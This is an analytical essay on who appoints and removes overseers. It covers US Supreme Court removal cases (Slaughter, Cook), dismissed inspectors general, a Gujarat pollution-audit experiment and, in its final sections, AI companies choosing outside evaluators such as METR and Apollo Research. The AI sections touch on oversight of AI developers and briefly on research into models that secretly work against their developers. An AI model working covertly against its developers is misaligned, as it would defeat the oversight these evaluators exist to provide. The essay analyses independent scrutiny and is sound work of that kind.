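Hamilton supplies much of the support for the president's power to dismiss. In *The Federalist 70* he defended a single president, arguing that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". When several people share a decision, each can blame the others, and the public cannot tell whom to punish. In *The Federalist 72* he described the officials who run the departments as the president's "assistants or deputies" and said they should owe their posts to his nomination and work under his supervision.

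Most of the dispute is over whether the president's power to supervise implies a power to dismiss at will. A president who may dismiss a commissioner only for neglect or misconduct can supervise him but cannot make him adopt the president's policy. Roberts thinks anything less than full control would let subordinates use the president's power against his wishes. Hamilton is difficult to cite in support of this view, because he wanted a single president but still expected the Senate to have a say in removals. Roberts answers that Hamilton's word "displace" may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton counted removal as part of the executive power. James Kent and Joseph Story, two leading legal writers of the early republic, had both taken the passage containing "displace" to be about removal.

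The majority is more convincing when it describes what the FTC does. The commission administers some 80 statutes, writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in the name of the United States. In 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. No one still defends Sutherland's claim that such a body exercises no executive power. Slaughter did not defend it, and Sonia Sotomayor deals with it in a footnote to her dissent.

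Slaughter asked the Court to accept any limit on dismissal that Congress could reasonably have chosen. Roberts objected that Congress could then take over the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor replied that the law had left Congress room to do this for ninety years, and Congress had never done it.

### Sotomayor's dissent

Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, begins by pointing out that the Constitution has no clause on the president's power to remove officers, and that the offices in question exist only because Congress created them. In her view, the phrase "executive power" cannot supply that power, because Parliament often restricted the English king's power to dismiss even senior officers, and the framers did not mean to give a president more power than a king had.

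Sotomayor also draws on the founding years. In 1790 Congress gave responsibility for the national debt to a five-member commission that included the vice-president and the chief justice. The president could not dismiss either of them from his main office. Roberts says that the president could still have removed them from the commission. Sotomayor answers that no president ever did, and that he could not have replaced them anyway. The other three members were cabinet members who served at the president's pleasure, so the example shows partial independence at most.

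Sotomayor's best evidence is that since 1887 Congress has created dozens of protected commissions, and more than a dozen presidents have accepted them. Within weeks of the Humphrey ruling in 1935, the House amended the bill for the National Labor Relations Board to add the same protection. Roberts replies that long use cannot legalise an unconstitutional practice. He notes that in 1983 the Court struck down the legislative veto, a device for overriding executive decisions, after Congress had written it into nearly 300 provisions. Sotomayor answers that the legislative veto broke explicit rules on how Congress makes law, while the rule against for-cause protection is an inference.

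Finally, she complains that no principle supports the exceptions. The majority leaves open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court, although it classes decisions by executive agencies as executive acts. It also exempts the Federal Reserve on historical grounds, and a companion ruling left one of the central bank's governors in office (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Talking Points Memo reports that Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined Roberts in *Slaughter*, dissented from the companion ruling and asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it.

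The dissenters have the easier historical argument because they need to show only that the question was open, and the evidence shows that it was. Roberts has to show that the first Congress settled it permanently. The mixed record is a reason for judges to leave the choice to Congress, though it does not prove that for-cause protection is wise or that Congress drew the line in the right place.

Between 1935 and 2026 the justices changed, but no amendment changed the president's powers over commissioners. The Court was unanimous in 1935, while in 2026 six Republican appointees outvoted three Democratic ones. Epstein and Posner's finding that shared ideology matters more than gratitude fits this well, since several of the six had doubted the 1935 ruling long before Trump's second term. Presidents helped widen their successors' power to dismiss through the justices they chose.

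### Gorsuch and the powers that came with independence

Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried in a separate opinion that the ruling would give the president more control over legislative and judicial powers. The FTC and similar agencies also make rules with the force of law and judge disputes under them. He suggests that Congress gave them these powers partly because it believed the president could not control the people who would use them. The Supreme Court has now removed those officials' protection from dismissal but left their powers in place.

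The historical evidence for such a bargain is fairly good. Robert Cushman, who wrote a history of the commissions in 1941, found that nobody had proposed a trade commission without also proposing that it be independent. James Landis, a New Deal lawyer who helped shape the theory of such agencies, observed that Congress tended to grant broader powers to independent ones. The main difficulty, as Gorsuch himself admits, is that Congress has also given sweeping powers to ordinary executive agencies. Perhaps Congress would have created a strong FTC under the president's control, but it is hard to believe that independence made no difference.

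His example is a company that has fallen out with the White House. It might survive an investigation by the broadcasting regulator, but the trade commission could then outlaw one of its business practices, the workplace safety agency could bring a case against it, and the financial regulator could announce a new offence. One person can now coordinate all these actions. Gorsuch recalls that in 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters over a late-night comedian's remarks.

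Congress could take the powers back, but the president can veto the bill. An override needs two thirds of each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A president with 34 loyal senators can therefore keep powers that an earlier Congress gave to someone else by simple majority. Gorsuch wants the courts to limit how much lawmaking Congress may delegate and to require that more disputes go before judges and juries in court. Until they do, his vote contributes to the concentration of power he warns about.

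A court that finds one clause of a statute invalid can strike out that clause alone or strike down the rest too. Roberts notes that the Court usually strikes out as little as possible. But if Congress granted powers on the condition that the officials holding them were protected from dismissal, deleting only the protection leaves a law that Congress might never have passed.

### Whether a commission checks the president

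Venezuela's Tribunal and Hungary's Constitutional Court could annul government actions, whereas the FTC mostly regulates companies. Defenders of the ruling can fairly say that a trade commission is not a rival branch, and that a new president who replaces its members is more like a new prime minister choosing a cabinet than like Hugo Chávez adding seats to a court.

They also say that an official whom nobody can dismiss is accountable to nobody. Rogers (2026), in *The executive branch needs an executive*, argues that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. This is true, but a president in a second term cannot stand again, so voters can then punish only the party. Commissioners could disagree with the president without being dismissed for it, but the president could dismiss them for neglect or malfeasance, their terms ended after seven years, and Congress controlled their budget.

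The majority argues, more subtly, that officials who escape the president's control are still subject to politics because they need money and goodwill from Congress. Roberts quotes a 2001 article making this point by Kagan, now one of the dissenters. If that is right, a for-cause rule gives another branch power over an official in practice, as the 1876 law did openly for the Senate.

Critics think the commissions restrained the president. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) says people once saw them as a check on his powers. Kettl's *Slaughter and the expansion of presidential power* (2026) says the ruling ended a century of independence for regulators. That independence was never complete, since presidents chose the chairs and the FTC's priorities shifted with each administration. Still, a president who wanted to use a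 regulator against an opponent had to persuade people who could refuse and keep their jobs.

How well the ruling fits with the court cases therefore depends on the agency. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who say that the government dismissed them unlawfully, so it reviews the acts of the president's administration. A president who can dismiss its members at will has the same kind of power over his reviewers that the governments in Caracas and Budapest wanted over theirs. Under the majority's test, such a board is no different from a trade regulator, because the test depends on what kind of power officials exercise, not on whom they are supposed to check.

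### Madison's two positions

Madison argued in Federalist No. 51, published in 1788, that the members of each department should depend as little as possible on the other departments. His view a year later that every executive officer should depend on the president can be reconciled with this rule, because it concerned relations within a single department. Keeping the Senate out of dismissals protected the executive's independence. A secretary of foreign affairs who needed the Senate's consent to stay in office would have had a reason to please the legislature, a problem Madison had complained of in Virginia.

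The reconciliation works for a foreign secretary because his job lies wholly within one branch of government. It works less well for a body that makes rules, prosecutes and judges. Madison met a small version of this problem in the same summer of 1789, when the House discussed the comptroller of the Treasury, who settled claims between citizens and the government. He said there might be strong reasons why such an officer should not serve at the president's pleasure, because the work was partly judicial.

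Sotomayor treats this speech as support for protected commissions. Roberts points out that Madison proposed a fixed term of years "unless sooner removed by the President". The comptroller would depend on the president, who could dismiss him, and on the Senate, which would have to approve his reappointment. Hamilton had condemned that double dependence in judges, but Madison seems to have wanted it for an officer with mixed duties. He did not try to make the comptroller independent of both.

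Neither side can claim Madison entirely. He would probably have disliked a commission that answered to no one, and he would have disliked even more a president who makes rules, enforces them and judges disputes about them. Gorsuch quotes Madison's warning in Federalist No. 47 against gathering all powers in the same hands.

### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists Congress's options. Congress can withdraw powers from an agency, split it up or abolish it. It can also prescribe procedures that an agency must follow before it acts, set a quorum for a commission's decisions, or require more than a simple majority for them. The Senate can reject nominees.

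A quorum requirement deters dismissals only by a president who wants the agency to act. If the FTC had needed three members to act, Trump's dismissal of the two Democrats would have stopped its work until the Senate confirmed someone new. *Removable at Will*, a December 2025 note from the law firm Proskauer, explains that without a quorum the National Labor Relations Board cannot decide appeals in unfair labour practice cases, which then stall indefinitely. A president who wants the board to do less benefits from leaving its seats empty.

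Voting rules have a similar weakness. Suppose a five-member commission with at most three members from one party needs four votes to act. When the commission is full, the president's party needs at least one vote from outside the party. If the rule were four fifths of the members in office, the president could dismiss the minority and the remaining three could meet the threshold alone. Requiring a fixed four votes prevents this, but the president could still paralyse the commission by dismissing enough members to leave fewer than four. The cap on members from one party wouldn't stop him, because it doesn't require anyone to fill the empty seats.

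Most of these measures would need a new law, which the president could veto, as he could an attempt to take powers back. The Senate can reject nominees without the president's approval, and Congress can withhold funding. Neither step keeps a dismissed commissioner in office, though a president who wants a working agency may have to nominate people the Senate will accept.

### Since the ruling

*Slaughter* formally concerned only the FTC, but members of dozens of other agencies have similar protections, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the president can now probably dismiss most of them at will. It also notes that Trump had dismissed dozens of officials from such agencies since January 2025, and that members of at least eight agencies had sued.

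The Court has not reopened those cases. On 30 June it declined to hear a case brought by a former member of the Merit Systems Protection Board (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). On 19 October it declined to review the case of Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump had dismissed from the labour board (Kruzel, 2026, *US Supreme Court will not review Trump's firing of labor board member*). The refusals set no precedent, but they left in place an appeals court's December 2025 decision that both boards' protections against dismissal were unconstitutional. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees gas pipelines and the electricity grid, may face the next test, according to Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court tees up new test of FERC's political independence*.

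A larger question is how far down the ranks the ruling reaches. Below the commissioners are "inferior officers", whom Congress may let a department head appoint, and below them are ordinary civil servants. The Court ruled in 1886 that Congress could protect some inferior officers from dismissal, and *Slaughter* did not overrule that decision. In August, CBS News reported in *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* that an appeals court would consider that autumn Trump's effort to dismiss two immigration judges, in a case that could affect federal workers generally. Madison's chain of dependence, which Roberts quotes with approval, runs down to "the lowest officers". At the hearing in *Slaughter*, the government's lawyer did not deny that the same logic covers inferior officers, and perhaps career civil servants.

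## What makes protection against dismissal hold: Trump v. Cook and the dismissed watchdogs

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court let the president dismiss trade commissioners at will but refused to let him remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Her protection is a few words in the Federal Reserve Act, which gives a governor a 14-year term "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". For the purposes of the case, the administration accepted that Congress could write such a rule but disputed how much it required. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices rejected its arguments, each of which would have made the rule ineffective in a different way.

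### Two mortgages and a letter

The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors with staggered terms, so one ends every two years. A president who waits for terms to end can expect to fill two seats in four years, plus any that open early. Cook joined in 2022, and her present term runs until 2038.

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who runs the federal housing finance agency, published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. In June 2021, before she joined the board, Cook had borrowed $203,000 to buy a property in Michigan. Two weeks later she borrowed $540,000 to buy one in Georgia. In both loan agreements she committed to using the property as her principal residence for a year, which often gets a borrower a lower interest rate. Within half an hour of the letter's publication, Donald Trump called on her to resign. Five days later he wrote to dismiss her,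 the first time a president had tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years.

Trump's stated reason was that the public must be able to trust the honesty of people who set interest rates and supervise banks. Cook denies fraud. In her fullest reply, reported in *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her* (Rugaber, 2026), she said that some documents had called one of the homes a vacation home and that any errors were unintentional. Trump may believe the accusation and also want her seat. Rugaber notes that removing her would let Trump's appointees become a majority of the board, and that he has long attacked the Fed for not cutting rates fast enough.

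### Whether a judge may examine the reason

The administration argued first that only the president can decide whether there is cause. It conceded that a court could step in if he gave no reason. For-cause protection would then require him only to write something down, which any president can do. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that judges cannot tell whether a president has given a cause without deciding what counts as one.

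Clarence Thomas, who dissented, did not go as far as the administration on this point, but he would leave judges little to review. They would have to presume that the president's reasons were valid and that the facts behind them were true, so an official whom the president had falsely accused could sue and still lose.

### How serious the reason must be

Second, the administration argued that "cause" covers any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, but not a disagreement over policy. Cook wanted it limited to inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or ineligibility for the post. Roberts set a standard between the two, a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it bears on the job. A court should ask whether the reason shows that the governor is unfit or whether the president simply wants a "more congenial"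 replacement.

If almost any fault is enough to justify dismissal, a president can choose whom to remove and then look for a fault. Suppose one adult in five has made a careless statement in old mortgage, tax or employment papers, and a president dislikes four of the seven governors. The chance that at least one of the four is vulnerable is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. Governors would know about this risk when they voted. Cook's lawyers say that the president and a third of his cabinet reportedly made the same kind of error, which, if true, suggests that she was singled out for another reason.

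Cook could still lose under this test. Because Roberts rejected her list, conduct from before she took office could count as cause. Thomas remarks that what Cook is accused of would get a bank's loan officer fired. A deliberate lie to a lender seems relevant to someone who regulates lenders, though an honest mistake is much less so. The justices could not tell which it was, because the record did not include the mortgage documents.

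### Notice and a chance to answer

The Court decided the case on procedure. Roberts held that before dismissing a governor, the president must explain the evidence and give the governor a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The president need not hold a trial or meet the governor, and an exchange of documents can be enough. Trump's lawyers suggested that he had given Cook notice with a social media post that read "Cook must resign, now!!!" and linked to a news article.

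The Federal Reserve Act does not mention notice or a hearing. Roberts took the requirement from rulings of 1901 and 1903, in which the Court had called both "essential" for officers with a fixed term. Thomas dismissed this as a stray line from two cases that the officers lost. He also listed many statutes in which Congress had explicitly required a hearing, and thought its silence here was deliberate. The majority replied that Congress wrote the Federal Reserve Act in 1913, soon after those rulings, and could rely on them. Thomas is more convincing on how Congress usually writes statutes, but a fixed term protected by "cause" would mean little if nobody had to hear the officer before ending it.

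A hearing before dismissal mainly helps the judge who later reviews the dismissal, because it forces the accuser to commit to a specific charge and evidence. Without a hearing, the judge has only an accusation to review. A hearing seldom changes the mind of a president who has already decided.

### Who holds the office during the lawsuit

The administration also argued that a court could not keep Cook in office while her case went on, and that at most she could win back pay at the end. Dismissed officials have often had to settle for back pay. Franklin Roosevelt lost the Humphrey case in 1935, but he had already removed the commissioner, and the government had to pay only the unpaid salary.

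A Federal Reserve governor earns a little over $200,000 a year. If the government owes only that salary for an unlawful dismissal, it can change a vote on interest rates for very little money. The Fed's rate-setting committee meets eight times a year, so Cook has been able to vote at about ten meetings since the letter of August 2025. Had she been removed in the meantime, no later judgment could have restored those votes.

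Roberts held that courts may keep a governor in office if she is likely to win and meets the other usual conditions for a temporary order. Thomas objected that the Court had never before upheld such an order against a president, and cited rulings from the 1880s and 1890s that courts of equity have no jurisdiction over removals. Roberts read those rulings as concerning the final decision on who is entitled to an office, and found older authority for protecting the person already in it until then. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), this part of the ruling may help officials well beyond the central bank, provided their dismissal was probably unlawful. Fewer officials can meet that condition after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

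### Why the central bank is different

Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority in both of that day's rulings. The rulings are hard to reconcile, because the Federal Reserve, like the trade commission, enforces the law against private parties. Thomas points out that the Fed can fine banks up to $1 million a day, ban individuals from working in banking and regulate debit card fees.

The majority answered by pointing to the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Congress kept them largely out of the president's control because people would not trust money that politicians could manipulate. Private stockholders chose 20 of the second bank's 25 directors. Thomas replied that these banks had no power to govern anyone else. Amy Coney Barrett, also dissenting, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter* and complained that the Court had settled a constitutional question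 nobody had asked it to settle. Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, the other dissenters, thought the Court should have dealt with the application in a short order the previous autumn instead of holding up the lower courts for nine months.

Kavanaugh defended the exception by its consequences, writing that leaving the question open after *Slaughter* could have caused turmoil in the world economy. He is probably right, and politicians have an incentive to favour growth before an election over stable prices after it. But this is an argument that independence is useful, and the Court had refused to accept that argument for other agencies. It applies just as well to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees. The Congressional Research Service expects any further exceptions to depend on whether an official has a counterpart from the founding era, and most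 modern watchdogs do not.

### The second attempt to remove Cook

Roberts noted that Trump was free to try again with proper notice. No court had yet tested the accusations against Cook. In August 2026, according to Semafor's *Trump takes his second swing at Fed’s Cook* (2026), a White House aide gave her three weeks to respond, quoting the Court's words about notice. In October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to hear the case. The phrase seems to come from President William Howard Taft, who used such a committee to investigate two customs officials. Roberts had cited Taft as an example of doing more than the law requires.

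The committee's three members are Trump's top economic adviser, the woman he chose to lead the employment discrimination agency and his pick for labour secretary (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). On the day Trump announced the committee, legal journalist Chris Geidner (2026) wrote that he thought the aim was to provide the least process that a majority of the Court would accept. Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" (PBS News, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). In November she refused to attend a hearing planned for December. The administration has threatened to go ahead without her and to hold her absence against her.

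Trump adopted the accusation, picked the people who will hear it and will decide what to do with their recommendation. The right to answer gives little protection before such a committee. Cook is protected now because a judge can examine the result and keep her in office in the meantime. Her refusal to attend carries a risk, because a judge who reviews the dismissal may have less of her evidence to weigh against the committee's findings. But attending would have made it easier for Trump to present the decision as fair.

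### Seventeen inspectors general

Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside federal agencies and report to both Congress and the agency's head. The president may dismiss them for any reason, but the Inspector General Act requires him to give Congress 30 days' written notice first. In 2022, after Trump had removed several in his first term, Congress required the notice to include a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons".

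On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, with immediate effect. The emails cited "changing priorities", and Congress got no notice. Trump called such dismissals common. The one real precedent was in 1981, when Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited and later rehired several, but the rule requiring 30 days' notice to Congress did not exist then.

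Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Trump had broken the act but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that if she did, he could send Congress the notice and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later. The president can try again in Cook's case too, yet she kept her post. After giving Cook notice, he would still need a cause to dismiss her, and a court could overturn his decision. To dismiss an inspector general, he only has to send Congress a letter and wait 30 days. The delay gives Congress time to object, which helps the inspector general if the majority wants to do so.

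The effect of the dismissals on the inspectors' work is harder to establish. Their joint council counted $93 billion in potential savings from the 2023 fiscal year's work, but that overstates actual savings because it includes money that agencies never saved. The offices stayed open with deputies as acting heads, and their career investigators can evidently still criticise senior officials. In December 2025 the Pentagon's office, under one of these deputies, published a report criticising Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth for sending sensitive military information over the messaging app Signal.

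Other events gave the inspectors reason to be cautious. In February 2025 the inspector general of the foreign aid agency reported that the administration's cuts had left nearly $500 million of food at risk of spoiling or being diverted. Trump dismissed him the next day. That autumn the White House budget office withheld money from the inspectors' joint council, and its spokesman called inspectors general corrupt and partisan. The Pentagon's example is only partly reassuring, because published reports cannot show how many investigations an acting head decided not to open.

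### Boards with too few members

Early in 2025, Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions, and Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board. He told Wilcox that she had not been acting in line with his administration's objectives, and gave Harris no reason. Lower courts reinstated both women, but in May 2025 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, let him keep them out of office while their cases continued.

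| Official | Limit on dismissal in the statute | In office during the lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa Cook | Cause | Yes |
| Rebecca Slaughter | Inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance | Only briefly |
| Gwynne Wilcox | Neglect or malfeasance, after notice and a hearing | Only briefly |
| Cathy Harris | Inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance | Only briefly |
| Eight inspectors general | 30 days' notice to Congress, with reasons | No |

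Wilcox had the strongest written protection of anyone in the table. Congress had explicitly given her the right to a hearing, while Cook's had to be inferred from two old cases. The wording made no difference once the Court thought the limit on removal was probably unconstitutional. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the justices saw more harm in letting a removed officer keep using executive power than in keeping a wrongly removed officer from her duties. They also wanted to avoid the disruption of repeated removals and reinstatements.

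Their order caused a different kind of disruption. The labour board has five seats and needs three members to decide cases. It had exactly three until Wilcox left. Except for a few weeks when court orders put her back, it then lacked a quorum until the Senate confirmed new members in December 2025. The Merit Systems Protection Board has three seats and needs two members, but it had only one from April to October 2025.

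A board with *s* sitting members and a quorum of *q* stops working after *s* − *q* + 1 dismissals, which in both these cases was one. Disabling a board stops unwelcome rulings much faster than filling it with loyal members, which takes several appointments and the Senate's consent.

Federal employees lost protection when Harris left the board, at a time when the administration was dismissing them in unusual numbers. In March 2025, while a court order kept her in office, she told the agriculture department to take back nearly 6,000 recently hired workers for 45 days because it had probably dismissed them unlawfully. She was out by mid-April. The board's administrative judges still heard individual appeals, but an agency that lost could take the case to the full board, which could not decide it.

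A board can also lose its quorum without any dismissals. The Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, under Trump and then Joe Biden, because the Senate confirmed nobody. When it regained one, about 3,800 cases were waiting, and the board took nearly three years to clear them. Some statutes guard against this by letting members stay for a time after their terms expire, until a successor arrives. That helps when the Senate is slow, but not when the president has dismissed the members.

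## When the inspected party chooses the inspector: factories in Gujarat and AI companies

The court cases cannot show how much it matters who chooses a checker, because governments that pack courts usually change laws and jurisdictions at the same time. Nobody can observe how different judges would have ruled in Hungary in 2013. An experiment on factory inspections came close to making that kind of comparison. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a random half of the factories in the study lost the right to choose their own pollution auditor.

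### How factories chose their auditors

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Factories with a high potential to pollute must hire an auditor every year. The auditors visit in three seasons, for about a day each time, and send their report to the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board can fine or close a factory that breaks the limits. The factory therefore appoints its own inspector and, because it can hire someone else the next year, has something close to removal power.

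As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to have technical degrees and get a new certificate every two years, which they could lose for filing inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. That limit should make an auditor less dependent on any one client, but the next client may also want a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency can still help an auditor win work.

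Prices suggest that many factories were not paying for real measurements. Factories left in the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and factory owners told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

### The experiment

The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, 240 of them stayed in the ordinary system as a control group. The other 233 came under new rules:

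- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

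The colleges' readings served as the measure of true pollution. Their staff sampled the same pollutants at the same points in the factory, typically ten days after the auditor. Late in the second year, they also repeated the auditors' sampling at some control factories, whose auditors did not know anyone would check. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution in both groups of factories.

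In the control group, 29 percent of audits reported a reading as within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a reading there attracts less attention from the regulator than a very low one. The 29 percent figure may not hold for the whole market, because the re-checks disproportionately covered control factories whose auditors also worked under the new rules.

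Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, a fall of 23 percentage points to about 6 percent. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

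Many audit firms worked in both groups, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports across the two groups, so the new rules did not work by bringing in more honest auditors. The same firm shaded its readings for factories that had hired it and reported more truthfully at factories that had not. Dependence therefore seems to have mattered more for these auditors than for US Supreme Court justices, as one would expect, because the auditors had no tenure and had to win new business every year.

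### Four changes at once

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from taking away the factory's choice. They argue that the rules depend on each other. Without re-checks, a factory could bribe an auditor it had not chosen, and if factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Randomly assigning auditors would also fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment did not test it. Only the accuracy bonus has separate evidence. It seems to have improved reporting by itself, but the bonus was not randomly assigned.

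Higher pay alone probably does not explain the change. The researchers estimate that taking real readings instead of inventing them would cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Auditors would have profited most by collecting the higher fee and still inventing readings, so something else must have discouraged them from doing so.

Re-checks are the obvious explanation for the result. If the colleges re-measure each reading with a probability of one in five, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one re-measured. A sceptic could therefore attribute the result to re-checking and give little weight to who chose the auditor. The experiment can't rule this out, but it does show that certificates, qualifications and term limits had not produced honest reports while factories chose and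 paid the auditors and hardly anyone re-measured the readings.

The result also comes from one state and mostly from textile factories. Roughly three in ten factories submitted no audit report in a given year, with or without the new rules. The auditors' visits were scheduled in advance, so a factory could run its filters harder on those days, but this would not explain why the auditors' readings differed from the colleges'.

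### Anthropic and METR

In autumn 2026 two leading AI companies each chose outside evaluators to work inside the company's offices and judge how dangerous its models are and how well it controls them.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Six METR employees have this access and use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

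Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits access well but appointment poorly, because a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, made this objection a month before the terms came out, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

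METR has more protection when it publishes. Anthropic cannot veto a report and may require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

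The first large report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on 5 November under looser terms. It discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. The work had started in August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower categories, which may explain the difference in terms.

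METR was free to publish its main conclusions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR judged Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic's public report said AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two, while the private version stated this with less certainty. METR calculated a speed-up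 of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

A figure just under a round number is weak evidence of shading, even though it resembles the Gujarat readings. In Gujarat, the pattern appeared across many audits and an independent measurement contradicted them, whereas this is a single uncertain estimate. Anthropic also gave METR the private figures that made the comparison possible, and METR published the disagreement. An auditor in Gujarat's ordinary system would have had little reason to publish one.

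### OpenAI and its four assessors

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, named four outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's pilot. Transluce staff get six weeks of access from early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. They can ask for more access and will report any requests that OpenAI refuses. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted version of the report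 goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. OpenAI describes this committee as independent, but the committee is part of the organisation under inspection.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

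OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit, but it mostly benefits the company when the finding is that its own safety tests are poor.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an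 approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Goodfire is the least like an inspector. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though refusing that much money suggests Goodfire values its independence.

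### Access in place of a fee

| Arrangement | Who picks the inspector | Who pays | Who can end it | Who controls the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | Factory | Factory | Factory, by hiring another firm | Auditor files it with the regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random draw | Central pool | Not the factory | Auditor files it; colleges re-check a fifth of readings |
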